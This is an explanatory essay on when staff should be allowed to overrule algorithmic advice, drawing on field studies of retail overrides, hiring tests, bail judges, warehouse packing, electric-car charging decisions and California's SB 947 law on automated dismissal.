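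The kind of failure may also affect trust. In Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic experiment, trust was higher with automatic action, but the automation's failures were missed conflicts, which did not undo anyone's work. Halvachi and colleagues also measured trust only after people first used a system. Someone who lives with it for a year might learn to predict its behaviour or disconnect it.

### Operators who cannot decline the system

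Letting people adjust forecasts improves results mainly by persuading more of them to use the algorithm. Trained operators usually have to use the system anyway. In the formula, *u*₀ and *u*₁ are then both 1, so the gain from wider use disappears and only −*c* remains. Letting these operators adjust the advice would improve their performance only if their adjustments improved the advice. Adjustments by students with no extra information made the advice slightly worse, but a trained operator may have important information that the system lacks.

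These experiments cannot show how well operators would use that knowledge in a hurry. None was designed to put forecasters under time pressure, and the penalty for a poor choice was tiny. In the second study, someone who was off by 24 percentiles earned ten cents less than someone who used the algorithm unchanged. Dietvorst and colleagues say that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

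Some decisions also leave no room for a small adjustment. An operator advised to close a valve can't usefully adjust that advice by two percentiles. A pilot could climb a little less steeply than a collision warning advises, but pilots already commonly respond too weakly to these warnings.

Researchers also cannot assume that people at work will use a right to adjust forecasts as often as students do. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* mentions RisCanvi, a Catalan system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Its users can modify its assessments, but they agree with the algorithm 96.8 per cent of the time.

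The fall in satisfaction under forced automation is more relevant to operators, because it occurred among people who could not decline the automation. But they gave their ratings after ten forecasts made for a few cents. An operator who has to follow a system every day might get used to it, or resent it enough to look for ways around it.

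## Managers and workers who may overrule an algorithm

Trained operators may know things that an algorithm does not. Economists call this private information. A shop manager may have heard that a rival is about to close, or a recruiter may have learned in an interview that an applicant hates using the telephone. Private information is the main argument for letting staff overrule an algorithm, and several companies have data on whether overruling it leads to better decisions.

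### Car parts that merchants kept in stock

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha report an experiment by a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool flagged products for removal from stores, and the retailer's merchants could override it. The retailer followed the tool's decisions in some stores and the merchants' decisions in others. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent.

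This experiment comes closer than most workplace evidence to a direct test of mandatory against optional advice, because the retailer removed merchants' discretion in some stores and kept it in others. But in the stores without discretion, the tool's decision took effect whether or not the merchants agreed, so the experiment compared optional advice with forced automation.

Merchants' overrides increased profitability for products in the growth stage but reduced it for mature and declining ones, a difference the average does not show. This is probably because the tool has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant may know that the cars it fits are getting old enough to need repairs. For an old part, the tool has years of sales data, and the merchant may be keeping it in stock out of habit.

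*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern at a large retailer. Managers there could improve forecasts by overriding the model when it had little past data or when conditions were very uncertain. Their overrides could do harm when colleagues pressured them or when their incentives conflicted with accuracy. For instance, a manager who is blamed for empty shelves but not for unsold stock has a reason to raise every forecast.

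A selective rule could therefore do better than either full discretion or none. Suppose that growth-stage products bring in 20 per cent of profit, and that overrides raise profit on them by 4 per cent but lower it on everything else by 8 per cent. Overrides then reduce total profit by 5.6 per cent. Banning them all would avoid that loss, but allowing them only for growth-stage products would raise profit by 0.8 per cent compared with a ban. The retailer would have to recognise the growth stage while it was happening, which is harder than identifying it afterwards.

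Zalando, a European online clothing retailer, has tried another selective rule. Algorithms set most of its prices, and managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied these overrides in two field experiments, in which the company blocked some that it expected to do badly and left the rest to managers' discretion. Experiments like these can show whether a company can identify poor overrides in advance, but they provide little evidence about a complete ban, which would also block the good ones.

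### Recruiters who hired against a test

Recruiters seem to have plenty of information that a computerised test lacks, because they interview applicants. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced such a test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green (the best), yellow or red. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

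People hired after the firms introduced the test stayed in the job about 25 per cent longer than people hired without it. Longer stays matter to these firms because they pay for several weeks of training, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often recruiters went against the ratings, counting an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one was. On average, recruiters made 22 per cent of the exceptions possible with their applicants. Recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) above average hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time.

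The test also helped less in places where recruiters made more exceptions. It lengthened workers' stays by about 26 per cent at a location with an average exception rate. The estimates imply a gain of about 45 per cent where the exception rate was one standard deviation below average, and 9 per cent where it was one standard deviation above. One sentence in the 2017 version of the paper states the reverse, but its own estimates contradict this.

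These comparisons need care because nobody assigned exception rates at random. A recruiter might make many exceptions because the green applicants in her area are unusually weak. She might also appear to make exceptions when green applicants turned down her offers, because the firms' data recorded hires but not offers. Either way, she could look like a poor judge of people when she had worse applicants to choose from. The comparison of operators who did and did not follow a planner's prompts had a similar weakness.

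Hoffman and colleagues compared recruiters at the same location who had similar applicants, and averaged each recruiter's exceptions over many rounds of hiring so that one weak group of applicants would have little effect. The result also held when they used only rounds with at least as many green applicants as vacancies.

The study's most direct check used applicants whom a recruiter had passed over but who were hired in a later month. If recruiters made exceptions for good reasons, the people they chose first should have stayed longer than the better-rated people they passed over.

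| Hired first, as an exception | Passed over and hired later | How much longer the passed-over group stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Green | 4% (imprecise) |
| Red | Yellow | 12% |
| Red | Green | 14% |

The exceptions did worse in every comparison, though the first difference is too uncertain to be strong evidence. One weakness is that most passed-over applicants were never hired. Those who were had waited and had impressed someone on a second look, so they may have been the most committed of the group, which would make the test look better than it was.

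In the six firms with data on output, workers hired by recruiters who made many exceptions worked no faster than others, so these recruiters do not seem to have been choosing speed over long service.

The study is good evidence that recruiters who often overrule this test do so partly from bias or error. It is weaker evidence for banning exceptions, because a recruiter who makes only a few may have sound reasons for them. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers and would be bad for those with valuable private information. They also expect managers' judgement to be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

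Individual differences were even clearer among judges making bail decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would therefore have improved most judges' decisions, but not those of the remaining tenth.

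An employer could let only people with a good record of overrides overrule an algorithm, but it would need a long record to do this fairly. If 100 people each made 20 overrides that were no more accurate than coin tosses, about six of them would still be right at least 14 times.

### Advice for people who may refuse it

A company can adjust its advice to allow for how people will respond to it, instead of restricting their discretion. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, tested this in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An algorithm told packers which box to use for each order and how to arrange the items in it. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, typically by switching to a larger box, which took more time and packing material.

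Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers departed from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes packers found a better solution because they had information the algorithm lacked. For example, they might notice that a coat would squash flat. At other times, they were unable or unwilling to follow a complicated arrangement exactly. A strict mandate would rule out the better solutions without making complicated arrangements any easier to pack. Pilots who respond too weakly to collision warnings similarly fail to follow an instruction exactly.

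The researchers built a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. The two-week experiment in 2018 covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to the Kellogg School's summary of the paper. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

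The result for packing time is more convincing than the one for switching, because some of the fall in switching could be automatic. Packers had less need to switch if the new instructions already called for a larger box. If the algorithm had prescribed a larger box for every targeted package, it would have prevented nearly all the switching, but about 70 per cent of those packages would have gone into larger boxes than their packers would otherwise have used.

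Workers were equally free to depart from both algorithms, so the experiment does not show what a mandate would do. However, some refusals were predictable enough for a designer to plan around. The same may be true of ordering stock. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that store managers repeatedly put off orders when a system recommended them and rushed to order when it did not. A designer could allow for a habitual delay by recommending orders slightly earlier, but managers who had to obey would then order too soon.

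The best advice can depend on whether people are free to refuse it. *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, by McLaughlin and Sinchaisri, sets out when a system should recommend something other than the best action. Suppose the best action would save a worker ten minutes, but only 30 per cent of workers accept the recommendation. A simpler action would save eight minutes, and 80 per cent accept it. If those who refuse save nothing, recommending the best action saves three minutes per worker on average, and recommending the simpler one saves 6.4. If the advice were mandatory and everyone obeyed, the system should recommend the best action.

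Another reason to tailor advice is that the person deciding may know things the algorithm does not. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that designers often concentrate on accurate predictions and do not model how a recommendation will affect the person's decision. Their 2023 plan for *An Online Experiment on Compliance to Recommendation Algorithms in a Hiring Task* describes a case where this could matter a lot. Participants would know which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm would know only the applicant's personality type. Participants would also know that all the engineering applicants were good.

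In a hypothetical example, ten applicants have the same personality type. Four are engineers, all of them good, and two of the other six are good. An algorithm that includes all ten recommends hiring, since six are good. An algorithm that leaves out the engineers, because the recruiter will hire them anyway, recommends rejection, since four of the other six are bad. The table shows how many of the ten decisions would be right.

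| Recommendation | Recruiter must obey | Recruiter ignores it for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Hire | 6 | 6 |
| Reject | 4 | 8 |

The second algorithm gives worse advice to a recruiter who must obey it and better advice to one who can use her own knowledge. An employer that made existing advice mandatory without redesigning it could therefore lose more than the recruiter's private information. A comparison that gave the same advice to recruiters who must obey and those who may overrule it could also favour whichever rule, mandatory or optional, the advice happened to suit.

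### Which refusals matter

When decisions follow one another, refusing an algorithm's advice early can make later choices worse, and it may be hard to tell which decision caused the loss. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri adapt a known result from reinforcement learning, the branch of computing that studies how to learn a sequence of actions from rewards, to show that the total loss can always be divided exactly among the decisions.

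For a task measured in minutes, let *V*(*s*) be the expected time left in situation *s* if the person makes the best choice there and at every later point. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected time left if she takes action *a* now and makes the best choices afterwards. The shortfall of an action is the difference,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

The expected total loss is the sum of the shortfalls at each decision, averaged over the situations that people actually reach. Each shortfall counts only the delay that perfect later choices could not recover. Any later mistake has its own shortfall, so no delay is counted twice.

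Suppose the driver of an electric car has to stop twice to charge it, and at each stop a system recommends how much to charge.

| Decision | Time left if she follows the advice | Time left if she refuses | Shortfall from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stop | 100 minutes | 140 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Second stop, after following the advice at the first | 50 minutes | 52 minutes | 2 minutes |
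| Second stop, after refusing it at the first | 80 minutes | 90 minutes | 10 minutes |

The times for the first stop assume that she makes the best choice at the second. If she refuses at the first stop, she takes 60 minutes to reach the second and then needs at least 80 more, for a total of at least 140. If she refuses there too, the journey takes 60 plus 90 minutes, or 150. That is 50 minutes longer than the best journey, which equals the sum of the two shortfalls, 40 and 10.

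If she refuses one recommendation in five at each stop, the first stop adds 0.2 × 40, or eight minutes, to her expected journey. The second adds 0.72 minutes, the sum of 0.8 × 0.2 × 2 for when she followed the advice at the first stop and 0.2 × 0.2 × 10 for when she did not. Her expected loss is 8.72 minutes, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the first stop, although she refuses equally often at both. Making the advice mandatory only at the first stop would cut the loss to 0.4 minutes, compared with eight minutes if it were mandatory only at the second.

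If a few refusals caused most of the loss, a company that looked only at the overall refusal rate would miss this and might spend a lot of effort enforcing advice that hardly matters.

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri applied the method to a game in which 490 people planned charging stops for an electric car. They report that the gap between the best and worst choices was 87 minutes at the start of the route, 23 minutes at one point in the middle and six minutes at another near the end. Refusals near the destination contributed almost nothing to the total loss.

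The direction of this result is plausible, but the figures are hard to reconcile. Running out of charge in the game added 300 minutes, so someone who began with an empty battery and charged too little to finish the first stretch should have lost far more than 87 minutes. The paper also gives a median loss of 18 minutes per round for people who received precise advice, but elsewhere it gives the gap between their results and the best possible ones as 223 minutes, the same as for people with no advice. These figures affect the size of the effects but not the theorem. The manuscript was still under review in 2026.

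The form of the advice may also have mattered in the game, though the same caution applies. Some participants received precise instructions, such as "charge 45 per cent", and others received broad guidance, such as "charge for this stretch and the next". The researchers counted 82 per cent of choices as compliant with precise advice and 51 per cent with broad advice. They included any choice within five minutes of the best, so someone who ignored the advice but chose well also counted as complying. When the advice stopped and the traffic changed, participants who had received precise instructions lost a median of 142 minutes, compared with 89 minutes for those who had received broad guidance.

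An employer can more easily check whether a worker charged 45 per cent than whether she followed a general strategy, so mandatory advice will tend to be precise. If the result from the game holds up, workers who must follow advice may be less prepared if the system fails. The game did not test this directly, because participants could ignore both kinds of advice.

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri also assume that the person has no relevant information that the algorithm lacks, so a refusal can never beat the best advice. If people did have such information, some refusals would save time, just as a merchant can be right to keep a part whose sales are about to grow. An employer deciding where to make advice mandatory therefore needs to know, for each decision point, how much harm a wrong choice would do and whether staff are likely to have information that the system lacks.

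### When software has authority over staff

Employers also use software to judge how people work. In a study in the January 2026 issue of *MIS Quarterly*, Jason Thatcher, a professor of information systems at the University of Colorado Boulder, and several colleagues found that workers push back when a bot has authority over them (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026). Thatcher says many people feel uncomfortable when a bot evaluates their work. He contrasts the usual idea of AI as a tool with systems that provide oversight, quality assurance or monitoring.

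The study is only indirect evidence about mandatory advice, because being judged by software is different from having to follow its advice. But the two often go together, since an employer that requires workers to follow advice has to check that they do, and the system that gives the advice can usually record this. A recruiter who accepts a test as one opinion among several might object if the same software told her manager each time she overruled it. The reaction could also be partly to close supervision, which people may dislike from a human manager as well.

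Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, according to the National Law Review, most employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the decision using the same data or other relevant information, such as personnel files. The employer must tell the worker that this has happened, and the worker can ask for a description of the data. The law does not cover gig workers, and employees cannot sue under it for lost wages.

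The law prohibits fully automatic dismissal, but how well it protects workers depends on how carefully the reviewer checks. A reviewer who sees only the data behind the software's recommendation could look at that data and still miss an error, as some people did in Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiments. A reviewer who also talks to the worker or the worker's supervisor is more likely to learn something missing from the software's data.
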